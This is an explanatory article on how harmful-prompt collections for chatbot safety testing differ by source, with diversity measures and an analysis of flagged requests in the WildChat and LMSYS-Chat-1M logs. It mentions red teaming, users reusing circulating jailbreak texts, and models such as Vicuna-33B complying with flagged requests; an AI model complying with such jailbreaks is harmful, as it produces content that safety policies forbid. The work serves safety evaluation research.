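# How harmful prompts from chat logs, crowdworkers and language models differ in what they cover

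## Three ways to collect harmful prompts, and how to describe their spread

A harmful prompt is a message to a chatbot that asks for, or tries to draw out, content that a safety policy forbids, such as abuse aimed at an ethnic group or help with a fraud. Companies and researchers collect thousands of these prompts to build and test safeguards. Developers teach a chatbot which requests to decline by training it on examples paired with the answers they want. They also train guard models, separate programs that flag harmful prompts before the chatbot answers them or harmful answers before the user reads them. To test safety, testers send a fixed list of harmful prompts and count the answers that break the policy. One labelled collection can be used for both training and testing, as Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out for image generators in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets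 Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*.

The effect of such training can be large. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) put a guard model trained on a mixed collection in front of a chatbot, and the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Most published collections, though, are for testing. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 112 were intended only for evaluation. Testers learn nothing from a collection about requests it leaves out, so the source of its prompts matters.

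### The three sources

A log-derived prompt comes from a recorded conversation in which somebody used a chatbot for their own purposes. Companies that run chatbots hold such records (provider logs), but outsiders see only the statistics the companies publish, so researchers often use public logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most prompts in these logs are harmless, so the first step is usually to run a moderation classifier, a program that labels text by harm category, to find the harmful ones. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's classifier to label prompts from both logs and included 944 harmful ones in their training set. An invented example of a harmful log-derived prompt is "can you redo this review so it sounds like a different customer, i already posted two".

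Crowd-written prompts come from workers whom researchers pay to try to make a model behave badly. This is a form of red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour. Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset is a widely used example. The workers have no use for the answers and make up the wrongdoing, as in "I want to ruin the café next door. How many bad reviews until it closes?" The organisers can shape the prompts before the workers start. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. One interviewee had fixed 22 categories of risk before the sessions began. Another worked from what users of a social chatbot had already tried and sorted the attempts into six types afterwards. Categories fixed in advance can leave out harms that nobody foresaw, while those drawn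 up afterwards depend more on the sorter's judgement.

A model-generated prompt is one that a researcher has told a language model to write for a dataset or test. A typical one might read: "Provide a detailed guide to writing fake reviews that damage a competitor's reputation." The researcher usually picks a list of harm categories, writes instructions for each, and collects and filters the output. Rao and colleagues did this for 13 kinds of harm, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. The method is inexpensive, and the researcher decides how many prompts each category gets. However, it risks mode collapse, in which the model mostly produces a few kinds of output although many others would be valid.

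All three invented prompts concern fake reviews, and a labeller would probably put them in the same category, but they are quite different to detect. The model-generated prompt is an overt request, meaning that its wording makes the harmful purpose plain. The log-derived prompt contains no alarming words, and only the remark at the end reveals the deception.

Datasets often mix the sources in very unequal amounts. Language models wrote roughly nine in ten of the harmful prompts in Rao and colleagues' training set, while 2,130 came from existing annotator-written datasets and the 944 from logs. The division into three also leaves out a fourth source, the researchers themselves. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who built them. Very few datasets contained natural conversations with a chatbot, while 21 of the 102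 published since 2023 were written entirely by language models. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older ones, so one collection's peculiarities can end up in many others. Companies also draw on all three sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests with production conversations, requests from human red-teamers and prompts from attacker models.

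### The reference population

A collection of harmful prompts is skewed if its shares of request types differ systematically from those in a stated reference population. At least three populations could serve as the reference. The first is all traffic, meaning everything that people send to a chatbot. The second is misuse traffic, the messages within that traffic that seek forbidden content. The third is the set of harms one most wants to prevent, weighted by how bad they would be, whether or not anybody is asking about them today.

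A collection can fit one of these and miss the others. A random sample of a chat log fits all traffic on that chatbot, but it is poor for testing a safeguard because so little of it is harmful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes a figure from WildChat of five self-harm messages in every 10,000. At that rate, finding 1,000 self-harm prompts would mean going through two million messages.

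*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, avoids the problem by using prompts ordered from contractors, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards and none recorded from real users. These equal shares suit its aim of grading every chatbot separately on each hazard. But they match neither kind of traffic, and they don't rank the harms, since defamation gets as many prompts as weapons of mass destruction.

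A calculation by Yu and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They took the rates at which models failed to refuse harmful requests in an existing benchmark and multiplied each by the share of such requests in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had refused similar proportions of requests for sexual content (81%) and requests about violence and extremism (85%). After weighting, the expected number of unrefused requests per 10,000 messages was about 115 for sexual content and only 12 for violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues offer this as an illustration, concede that WildChat is itself a biased sample, and stress that frequency is different from severity. *AILuminate* follows the usual definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. On that definition, traffic can supply only the probability, and the severity of each harm has to come from another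 source.

Prompts taken from a chat log do not necessarily represent typical traffic. OpenAI builds one of its test sets from production conversations, but it chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

### Measures of spread

Dataset makers often call their collections diverse without elaborating. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse. Only about half of the datasets' makers explicitly justified the need for diverse data, and some treated size as if it were diversity. Four measures allow more definite claims about a collection's diversity.

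**Category share** is the number of prompts in a category divided by the total in the collection. The head of a collection is the few categories that contain most of its prompts, and the tail is the many categories that each appear rarely.

**The effective number of categories** condenses all the shares into one figure. If p is the share of each category in turn, it equals

exp(−Σ p ln p),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. The formula comes from ecology, as *The Vendi Score* (2022) explains, where it describes the mix of species in a habitat. A habitat with a value of h is as diverse as one with h equally abundant species, in the reading that *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) gives.

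If 100 prompts are split evenly among four categories, such as insults, fraud, drugs and privacy, each term of the sum is 0.25 × 1.386. The four terms add up to 1.386, and the exponential of that, the effective number, is 4.0. If 85 of the prompts are insults and each of the other categories has five, the sum is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150, or about 0.588, and the effective number is 1.8. This collection still contains all four categories, but it is less spread out than one divided evenly between two.

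The effective number would still be 1.8 if the 85 prompts were about fraud, so it has to be read alongside the category shares. It also depends on how the categories are defined. If a labeller merges two of four equal categories, the effective number drops from 4.0 to 2.8 even though the prompts are the same. It can never exceed the number of categories in the scheme. *AILuminate* has 12 categories and, by design, an effective number of exactly 12. Values from different schemes are therefore not comparable. The formula also treats all categories as equally different from one another. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) aims to remove this limitation by including the similarity between items.

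**Mean pairwise cosine similarity** does not require categories. A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The measure is the average over every pair of prompts (4,950 pairs for 100 prompts), and a high average means a narrow collection. Many papers instead report the mean pairwise distance, which is one minus this average.

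Very different sets of prompts can have the same average similarity over pairs. A set with 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of an unrelated one has 4,950 pairs. Of these, 2,450 have similarity 1 and the rest have 0, so the mean is 0.49. A hundred different prompts that all moderately resemble one another could have the same mean.

Tests on real text support this worry. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance ranked simulated data fairly well. On sentences from Wikipedia, its correlation with the true order was only about half as high, several other measures beat it, and its results changed with the embedding model. None of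 the 21 measures responded to one property alone. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. But it is the most common measure in the literature, so any comparison of published collections has to use it, and small differences in it are weak evidence that one collection is more diverse than another.

**The near-duplicate rate** is the share of prompts removed when only one is kept from each group whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It would be 98% in the example with 50 copies each of two prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled 1,063 prompts from three published benchmarks and a small handwritten supplement, then removed 183 of them at a threshold of 0.85, a rate of 17%. Of the 183, 160 came from AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts written by a language model. Some of those may have duplicated prompts in the other benchmarks rather than each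 other, so the figure may overstate how repetitive AdvBench is on its own. The rate also depends on the threshold and tends to rise with the size of a collection, because each new prompt has more existing prompts it could resemble.

A collection can be wide in topic but narrow in wording, so these measures can't replace one another. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had worked with BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories, and found that most of its sentences reworded the same harmful action, which category shares would not reveal. Bavalatti and colleagues therefore measured spread in wording separately from spread in meaning, using the proportion of distinct word sequences for the first and the distance between embeddings for the second.

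None of the four accounts for severity, so a request for a fake review and a request for help with a murder each count as one prompt. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their levels.

The measured spread also depends on who or what labels the prompts. Rao and colleagues had three people judge whether each prompt in their test set was harmful at all, and the judges' agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels from different datasets tend to agree even less. Bavalatti and colleagues relabelled about 120,000 image prompts under a single scheme because the datasets' makers had used terms such as "NSFW" and "sexual content" interchangeably. The problem is worse for chat logs because the same classifier often decides which prompts count as harmful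 and assigns their categories.

### The usual summary, as claims to test

A common shorthand has it that harmful prompts from logs are sexual and mild, those from crowdworkers are stereotyped, and those from language models are templated and overt. This bundles together claims that call for different evidence:

- That logs are sexual is a claim about category shares, and it can be true of misuse traffic while sexual requests remain a small part of all traffic.
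- That logs are mild is a claim about severity, which needs a separate rating.
- "Stereotyped" might mean that crowdworkers write a lot about prejudice against social groups, or that they fall back on stock ideas of wrongdoing. Category shares bear on the former, and similarity and duplicates on the latter.
- "Templated" is about wording.
- "Overt" requires somebody to judge how plainly each prompt gives its purpose away.

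Evidence is mixed for the broader assumption that real people produce more varied text than models do. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) compared real conversations with synthetic ones and found that the synthetic set formed several dense clusters, while the real set did not. But *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that users sampled at random from WildChat were not necessarily more diverse than the users in recent synthetic datasets, though it compared personal attributes, not harmful requests. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) does deal with harmful content, and its synthetic scenarios were more spread out than most of the eight existing benchmarks it tested, as measured by mean pairwise distance and the area that the embeddings span. However, a version of the area measure came last in the tests by Su and colleagues.

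## What harmful requests in public chat logs ask for

Two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, can be used to check whether harmful prompts from chat logs tend to be sexual and mild. Each has about a million conversations, with labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier. Sexual requests are the most common type of harmful request in both logs, by a much wider margin in WildChat. There is less evidence on mildness because neither log includes severity ratings.

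### What the labels count

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that people had with 25 language models on a free website between April and August 2023. Visitors needed no account and could talk to one model or compare two side by side. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged at least one message, from either the user or the model, in 54,427 of the conversations (about 5%).

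For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The first release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns (single messages from a user), and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one classifier flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers read turns that only one classifier had flagged, they judged most of them toxic, so each classifier missed many toxic turns that the other caught.

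Questions about coding and software are the largest group in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while help with writing accounts for 62% of a sample of English conversations in WildChat. The two logs also differ in their harmful content, based on counts for OpenAI's five main labels. A message can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | LMSYS-Chat-1M: flagged conversations | Share of all flagged conversations | WildChat: share of all user turns | Share of all flagged user turns |
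|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% | 5.93% | 98% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% | 0.70% | 12% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% | 0.79% | 13% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% | 0.14% | 2% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% | 0.05% | 1% |

The WildChat paper gives two figures for sexual content and does not reconcile them. The share is 88.51% of toxic user turns in the text, but the ratios in the appendix (5.93 out of 6.05) imply the 98% in the table. On either figure, sexual requests make up a far larger share of harmful requests in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

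The effective number of categories quantifies this difference. It is the exponential of the entropy of the category shares, with a maximum of 5 here. Because labels overlap, each category's share is calculated from the total number of labels. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 69,088 labels, of which 49% are sexual, 31% harassment, 14% violence, 5% hate and 1% self-harm. The entropy is 1.19 and the effective number is about 3.3. In WildChat, 78% of the labels are sexual, the entropy is 0.76 and the effective number is 2.1 (or 2.2 with the paper's lower figure for sexual content). A sample of harmful prompts from "real users" will therefore have quite a different mix depending on which log it comes from.

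Some of the gap could come from the units, since the LMSYS-Chat-1M figures are for whole conversations, including the models' answers, and the WildChat figures are for user turns. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) allows a closer comparison. It reports that the classifier flagged 3.65% of the 1.5 million user turns in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and flagged 2.58% as sexual. Sexual content therefore makes up 71% of flagged user turns, compared with 62% of flagged conversations. Harassment and hate together make up 30% of flagged user turns, about twice their largest possible share in WildChat. So the difference in units explains only part of the gap, although these figures cover only English.

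The choice of classifier matters at least as much. Detoxify labelled 4.81% of WildChat's user turns as sexually explicit, or 59% of all the turns it flagged. The obscenity and insult labels each applied to about a third of flagged turns. The same log has an effective number of about 4.1 under Detoxify's six labels. The two schemes' values are not comparable, but Detoxify's output alone would not suggest that harmful requests in WildChat are almost all sexual.

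The mix also varies between models within a log. Zheng and colleagues categorized the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a model's answer was flagged. Sexual content was involved in 93% of these conversations with Vicuna-33B and 62% of those with Alpaca-13B, where harassment made up much of the rest.

### Repetition in the head

The same texts recur often in both logs. Many WildChat users pasted in, word for word, jailbreak texts that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of the seven most prominent. The most common appears 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times per user, and the seven together appear 9,845 times. Another came from more users (531) but appears only 2,337 times. The two texts with the lowest success rates also had the fewest uses per user, so people may have kept reusing the ones that worked.

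Several of the seven have names that refer to erotica, which suggests that copying adds to the log's large share of sexual requests. But copying can't account for most of that share. WildChat has roughly 160,000 flagged user turns, and the 9,845 copies would make up only about 6% of them even if all the copies were flagged.

A larger source of repetition is a small group of people who ask for stories. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release were requests for fiction. Just 2% of the users making these requests, or around 200 people on their estimate of about 10,000 users, produced more than 80% of them. Some asked for the same story repeatedly for months, changing a detail each time. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. Much of the most common content in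 WildChat may therefore reflect the tastes of a few hundred enthusiasts. The user counts are uncertain because the log identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses, which can change or be shared.

Zeng and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for hostile or coercive messages using a word list and the log's moderation labels, and 37.4% of the flagged turns exactly repeated an earlier one. Jailbreak attempts were the most repetitive, with only 2,199 distinct texts among the 6,403 turns the word list matched.

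Scripts probably generated some of these messages. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, tried to keep only prompts that a person had typed. They discarded opening messages that occurred more than three times or shared their first or last 25 characters with others, which left 295,000 of the 777,000 English conversations. The rule is crude and will have removed some messages that real users happened to begin the same way. Still, Zeng and colleagues were left with a similar number, 291,000, when they removed only exact duplicates among the opening messages.

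Templates may also help explain why harassment makes up such a large share of this log. Zeng and colleagues inspected turns that the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but their own word list had not. The main pattern was a fill-in template that asks for toxic remarks and changes only the social group. One person with a script could quickly add hundreds of such prompts to the harassment count. Removing exact duplicates would not catch them, because each names a different group.

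### How serious the requests are

Moderation scores are a poor guide to severity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Schneider and colleagues found a question about the body measurements of adult film actresses that scored 0.36 for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 1, while a request for a sexual story about a 13-year-old scored 0. A collector who kept only high-scoring messages would miss the request about the child.

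Human labels avoid that problem, but the main hand-labelled set records only whether a prompt is toxic. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled opening messages from the Vicuna chatbot's demonstration site, which also supplied conversations to LMSYS-Chat-1M. Four researchers labelled the messages after setting aside those to which an automatic scorer had given a very low toxicity score. In an earlier trial, this shortcut missed one toxic message in 48. Of the final 10,166 prompts, 7.10% were toxic. Jailbreak attempts made up 1.75% of all prompts, or about a quarter of the toxic ones.

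ToxicChat also shows that the published label counts may miss most harmful prompts. In the hand-labelled part of its test half, OpenAI's classifier of the time found only 11.7% of the toxic prompts. The rate may have been higher for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was labelled in a separate run of the classifier, but Zheng and colleagues also warn that it missed many harmful conversations. A label of toxic or not toxic doesn't show how serious the missed prompts were. The logs are milder than the label counts suggest if those prompts were milder than the ones the classifier caught, and more serious if they were politely worded requests for dangerous help.

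The best evidence for the mildness of harmful requests in chat logs comes from WildChat, where the typical flagged English conversation is a request for a story, often an erotic one. Gupta and colleagues had a language model read the first three exchanges of each conversation and decide whether the user was asking for fiction. On 300 conversations that they also labelled themselves, 97% of those the model called fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of those that were. OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify labelled 94,870 of the 573,453 English conversations toxic, and 67,744 of these (71%) were requests for fiction. The language model also marked 57,724 conversations as sexually explicit, and nine in ten of those were fiction.

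Fictional requests can still be harmful, however. Gupta and colleagues defined fiction broadly as anything not grounded in real-world facts, including role-play and "what if" questions as well as stories. A sexual story about a child is fiction and still among the most serious requests a chatbot can receive. Someone can also put a dangerous question inside a story. The 71% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of flagged conversations that are harmless fantasy than as an estimate of that share.

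The other 27,126 flagged conversations were not fiction. Only 5,493 conversations in the whole English log were explicit but not fiction, so at least 21,633 flagged conversations, or 23% of all those flagged, were neither fiction nor explicit according to the model's labels. This group would include most of the serious requests for real-world help, but also insults, false alarms and some sexual conversations that the model missed, since it found only 69% of the explicit ones in the test sample. Serious requests could therefore make up anywhere from a very small share to about a quarter of the flagged conversations in English WildChat, not counting any within the fiction. Requests for help with fraud or hacking may not have been flagged, because OpenAI's five labels include no category for them.

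Insults are a smaller part of the logs than the harassment label implies. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the 16,484 user turns flagged for harassment or hate to estimate how many were aimed at the chatbot. The share was 35% among turns that their word list had also matched and 8.1% among the rest, or about 13% when weighted by the number of turns in each group. One of the researchers rejudged 22 turns from the second group and agreed with the model on all of them. Most of the turns not aimed at the chatbot were requests for toxic text, such as racist jokes or stories, or were erotica full of swearing. Requests for racist text are more serious than swearing at a chatbot because the text can be posted or sent to someone.

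Harmful content in chat logs usually starts with the user. Schneider and colleagues read 500 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which at least one message had a toxicity score of 0.25 or more, and traced what led to the most toxic message. Usually the user had demanded toxic content outright or strongly invited it, and models very rarely produced it unprompted. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports a similar pattern for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. In every category of harm, the first harmful message in a dialogue came from the user more often than from the chatbot. This makes the counts of flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M more useful for studying harmful requests, because there is usually such a request behind a flag even when the model's answer triggered it.

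Schneider and colleagues also disagreed with the classifier on 8% of their 500 conversations. They considered 4.6% plainly misclassified, such as a programming question about removing "children", a term for nested elements in a web page. They considered another 3.4% toxic only in some contexts. These figures are the closest the studies come to counting curiosity or argument that a classifier mistook for misuse, and they suggest that such mistakes are a small part of what OpenAI's classifier flags with some confidence. WildChat's toxic label may include more of them, since Zhao and colleagues set a low threshold of 0.1 for Detoxify.

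Flagged requests are still common in newer data, which add little information about their severity. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story prompts in WildChat, found that erotic, explicit and toxic content remained prevalent even after WildChat's creators had taken steps to reduce harmful material. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations on several commercial chatbots, depending on the detection method. The rate was about 3–4% on Perplexity, an AI search service, and 11–13% on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

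A later WildChat release is several times larger. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 1.54 million toxic conversations were removed from it, leaving 3.20 million. Toxic conversations would then make up almost a third of the total, compared with 17% of the English conversations in the first release. Users' requests did not necessarily become more harmful. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes late in the period covered by the larger release, when people or programs sent many prompts built on identical templates. The templates they describe were for harmless tasks such as translation, but the spikes show how a few people or programs sending many prompts can change the proportions of a log.

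### The tail

Hate and self-harm make up small shares of both logs, but the logs are large enough to contain a useful number of examples. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 863 conversations flagged for self-harm, and the 0.05% of WildChat user turns flagged for it amounts to roughly 1,300. A dataset maker could fill a category from either log, provided that the prompts are not mostly duplicates.

Other parts of the tail have no label of their own. Zhao and colleagues read through WildChat prompts and found several features missing from tidier datasets. Users often don't make clear what they want until a second exchange. They mix languages, sometimes within one message, and change the subject halfway through a conversation. A considerable portion of the prompts concern politics, including loaded questions about named politicians and wars. These observations describe all WildChat traffic, so they don't show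 how common these features are among harmful prompts.

Political prompts appear among the flagged conversations that Schneider and colleagues read. Their category for messages that are toxic only in some contexts includes a complaint about how a country treats women and a claim about murder rates among ethnic groups. Whether such a message is harmful depends on whether it is true and what the user means to do with it. The category makes up 3.4% of the sample, about 17 conversations, which is too few to break down further.

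Harmful requests in languages other than English have been studied much less. English accounts for 53% of the turns in WildChat, followed by Chinese with 13% and Russian with 12%. Yet Gupta and colleagues studied only the English conversations, as did Schneider and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues for LMSYS-Chat-1M. ToxicChat is more than 99% English. Most of what is known about fiction, insults and who starts the toxicity therefore comes from English conversations, and the patterns could differ in the nearly half of WildChat that is in other languages.

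Harm that develops over several messages is also hard to count, because ToxicChat contains only opening messages and the classifier behind LMSYS-Chat-1M's labels labeled each message by itself. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one user turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. A user who has obtained part of a sexual story may write only "tell me more". Schneider and colleagues cite such follow-ups as one reason later messages score lower. They also found a crude sexual follow-up question that scored 0.01. A dataset built from single flagged messages will contain the blunt opening request but usually lack the follow-ups, which make sense only alongside the rest of the conversation.

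Flagged messages are somewhat more common at the start of a conversation. In English LMSYS-Chat-1M, the classifier flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts and other coercive messages were most common in the first turn, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second, perhaps because users arrive with a prepared text. Insults and threats instead became more common in conversations with at least twelve user turns, rising from 0.53% of messages in the second turn to 1.25% in the twelfth. The size of this rise is uncertain because the word list used to find these messages is unreliable for insults, with only 30% of checked matches being genuine. Frustration is a plausible cause, because hostile messages followed 3.16% of the answers in which a model apologised and 1.66% of the others.

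## How the website, its users and the filter shape a log

Sexual requests are the largest group of flagged requests in both public logs. The amount of sexual content seems to depend largely on the websites where researchers gathered the logs, rather than on what people in general want from chatbots. Role-play and romance make up very little of the traffic on ChatGPT and on Anthropic's assistant, Claude. But sexual requests could still make up most of the *harmful* messages on those services. The companies' usage statistics are shares of all messages, so they don't show what share of harmful messages are sexual.

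A message passes through several stages before it ends up in a dataset of harmful prompts, and the mix of requests can change at each one. A user has to visit the site, pick a model and type the request, and the model's answer affects whether they continue. A classifier then has to flag the message, and the researchers have to publish it.

### Who visits

WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face Spaces, where developers host demonstrations of AI models, so Zhao and colleagues expect most users to have had some connection to the IT industry. The link also circulated on several subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), whose members may be overrepresented. Users didn't need an account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration, which would bias the log towards toxic content. Their evidence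 is thin, as they cite only a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News and did not test the idea by running the same chatbot with compulsory accounts.

The site may also have put some people off by making visitors agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish what they wrote. Someone planning a fraud has more reason to mind this than someone anonymously asking for an erotic story. If many people left for this reason, the consent screens raised the share of sexual requests in the log and lowered the share of criminal ones, but the paper has no data on who left.

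WildChat's visitors also came from different places than ChatGPT's users. About 30% of them had IP addresses in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, so they probably used the site as a free way around that restriction. Spanish accounts for less than 3% of turns in WildChat, far behind Chinese and Russian. On ChatGPT, the leading languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

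Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to the LMSYS site were mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The site encouraged them with regularly updated chatbot rankings. People testing a model often check what it will refuse, so some harmful requests in this log probably came from curiosity about the model rather than a desire for the content.

Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's classifier on other collections, which gives a rough idea of how much the setting matters. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post publicly. The classifier flagged 0.16% of its user turns, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. It flagged 0.08% of user turns as sexual in ShareGPT and 5.93% in WildChat. In Open Assistant, a training set written by volunteers, it flagged 0.53% of user turns, nearly all of them for harassment, and only 0.02% of user turns for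 sexual content. So the classifier does not flag mainly sexual content in every collection. ShareGPT is not a neutral sample, though, because few people would post their sexual conversations publicly. The rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic at the time was probably between those of ShareGPT and WildChat.

### Which model they pick, and what it refuses

Some models in LMSYS-Chat-1M received far more harmful requests than others. Zheng and colleagues counted, for each of seven models, the conversations in which the classifier flagged a user message and those in which it flagged an answer.

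| Model | All conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 (3.2%) | 13,463 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 (4.9%) | 2,112 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 (22.8%) | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 (2.8%) | 53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 (2.3%) | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 (5.0%) | 109 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 (3.5%) | 18 |

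Users sent flagged messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and in 2% to 5% of those with the other six models. Vicuna-33B accounted for 3% of the log's conversations but at least 13% of those with any flagged message.

How visitors reached each model partly explains this. Vicuna-13B was the site's default, so its figures include everyone who never chose a model. People who talked to Vicuna-33B had either picked it or got it at random in the site's comparison mode. Random assignment would not produce such a large difference, so the extra flagged requests probably came from people who picked it. They may have known it would comply, since it has almost as many conversations with flagged answers as with flagged requests, although Vicuna-13B was nearly as compliant.

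A few persistent users or scripts could also have produced the concentration, because Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts. They found signs of scripts elsewhere in the log. When they grouped the user prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity, two clusters contained many messages built on the same template. But neither is among the three clusters they describe as unsafe, and nothing links either to Vicuna-33B.

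The concentration of flagged conversations in Vicuna-33B raises the log's sexual share only slightly. At least 6,279 of the model's flagged conversations involve sexual content, but without them and its other conversations, the sexual share of all flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M would still be about 58%, down from 62%. A dataset maker who samples flagged conversations at random will still take about one in eight from Vicuna-33B users.

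Refusals could raise or lower the number of harmful requests in a log, because a user who meets one may reword the request and try again, or may leave. The counts for LMSYS-Chat-1M don't clearly favour either effect. Llama-2-13B-chat hardly ever gave a flagged answer and received few flagged requests. GPT-4 also refused most flagged requests, but it had the second-highest rate of them, perhaps because it was the most famous model on the site and people wanted to test it.

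Refusals have a clearer effect when researchers select prompts by the answers they received. In April and May 2023, the share of toxic turns in WildChat was higher among the chatbot's answers than among users' messages. After June, the share among answers fell sharply, to below that among users' messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update of OpenAI's models on 27 June. Researchers who keep only the prompts that drew a harmful answer will therefore take a disproportionate number from the first few months of the log.

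### What the classifier can flag

The five OpenAI labels behind both logs' published counts leave out other harms besides fraud and hacking. A request for a stranger's home address fits none of the labels, and neither does a technical question about a weapon that mentions no injury. The counts include such requests only if something else in the message triggers one of the labels.

Missing labels also inflate the shares of the categories that do have labels. Suppose a log contains 100 harmful messages, of which 50 are sexual, 10 are violent and 40 are about fraud. A classifier that catches every sexual and violent message but no fraud will flag 60 messages. The sexual share will then appear to be 83% instead of 50%, and the effective number of categories will drop from 2.6 to 1.6. The size of this error in the two logs is unknown, because nobody knows how many fraud, weapons and privacy requests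 they contain, but it always makes the sexual share look larger than it is.

OpenAI's classifier gained labels for illicit activity too late for either log's original counts to include them. The labels came with a new model that OpenAI announced on 26 September 2024 in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). According to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, the "illicit" label applies to content that gives advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and a further label covers wrongdoing that involves violence. According to a post in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the classifier returns the "illicit" label only if the developer requests the new model by name, so existing users did not get it automatically.

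Relabelling the logs with the new model would be easy, because the conversations are public and the classifier is free for developers. The counts would include many fraud and hacking requests for the first time, but shoplifting, tax fraud and malware would share one label, and there would still be no label for privacy. The results would also be more reliable outside English, where OpenAI reports the largest gains in accuracy. That matters for WildChat because almost half of its turns are in other languages, where the older classifier was weaker.

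The older classifier had trouble even with the five harms it was built for. Zheng and colleagues collected 110 messages from their log, most of them toxic messages that one version of the classifier had missed, and labelled them by hand. The next version, from August 2023, scored 0.36 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.71 when given written definitions of the five categories. Zheng and colleagues picked the messages for being hard, so the scores don't measure how much the classifier misses overall, but they do show that a different labeller could find a different set of harmful prompts in the same log.

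Hand labels such as those in ToxicChat can avoid the problem of missing categories. Lin and colleagues labelled messages from the Vicuna site, though, so their labels correct for the classifier but not for who visited the site.

### What the researchers release

The last selection happens before publication and removes some of the most serious requests. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* reports that WildChat's 2025 release began with 4,804,190 conversations and had 4,743,336 left after the removal of every conversation that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for sexual content involving minors. The 60,854 deleted conversations were 1.3% of the total and about 4% of those flagged as toxic. There are obvious legal and ethical reasons to delete them, but doing so makes the sexual requests in the published log milder than those that users sent. Some serious ones will remain, since the classifier can miss even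 an explicit mention of a child's age.

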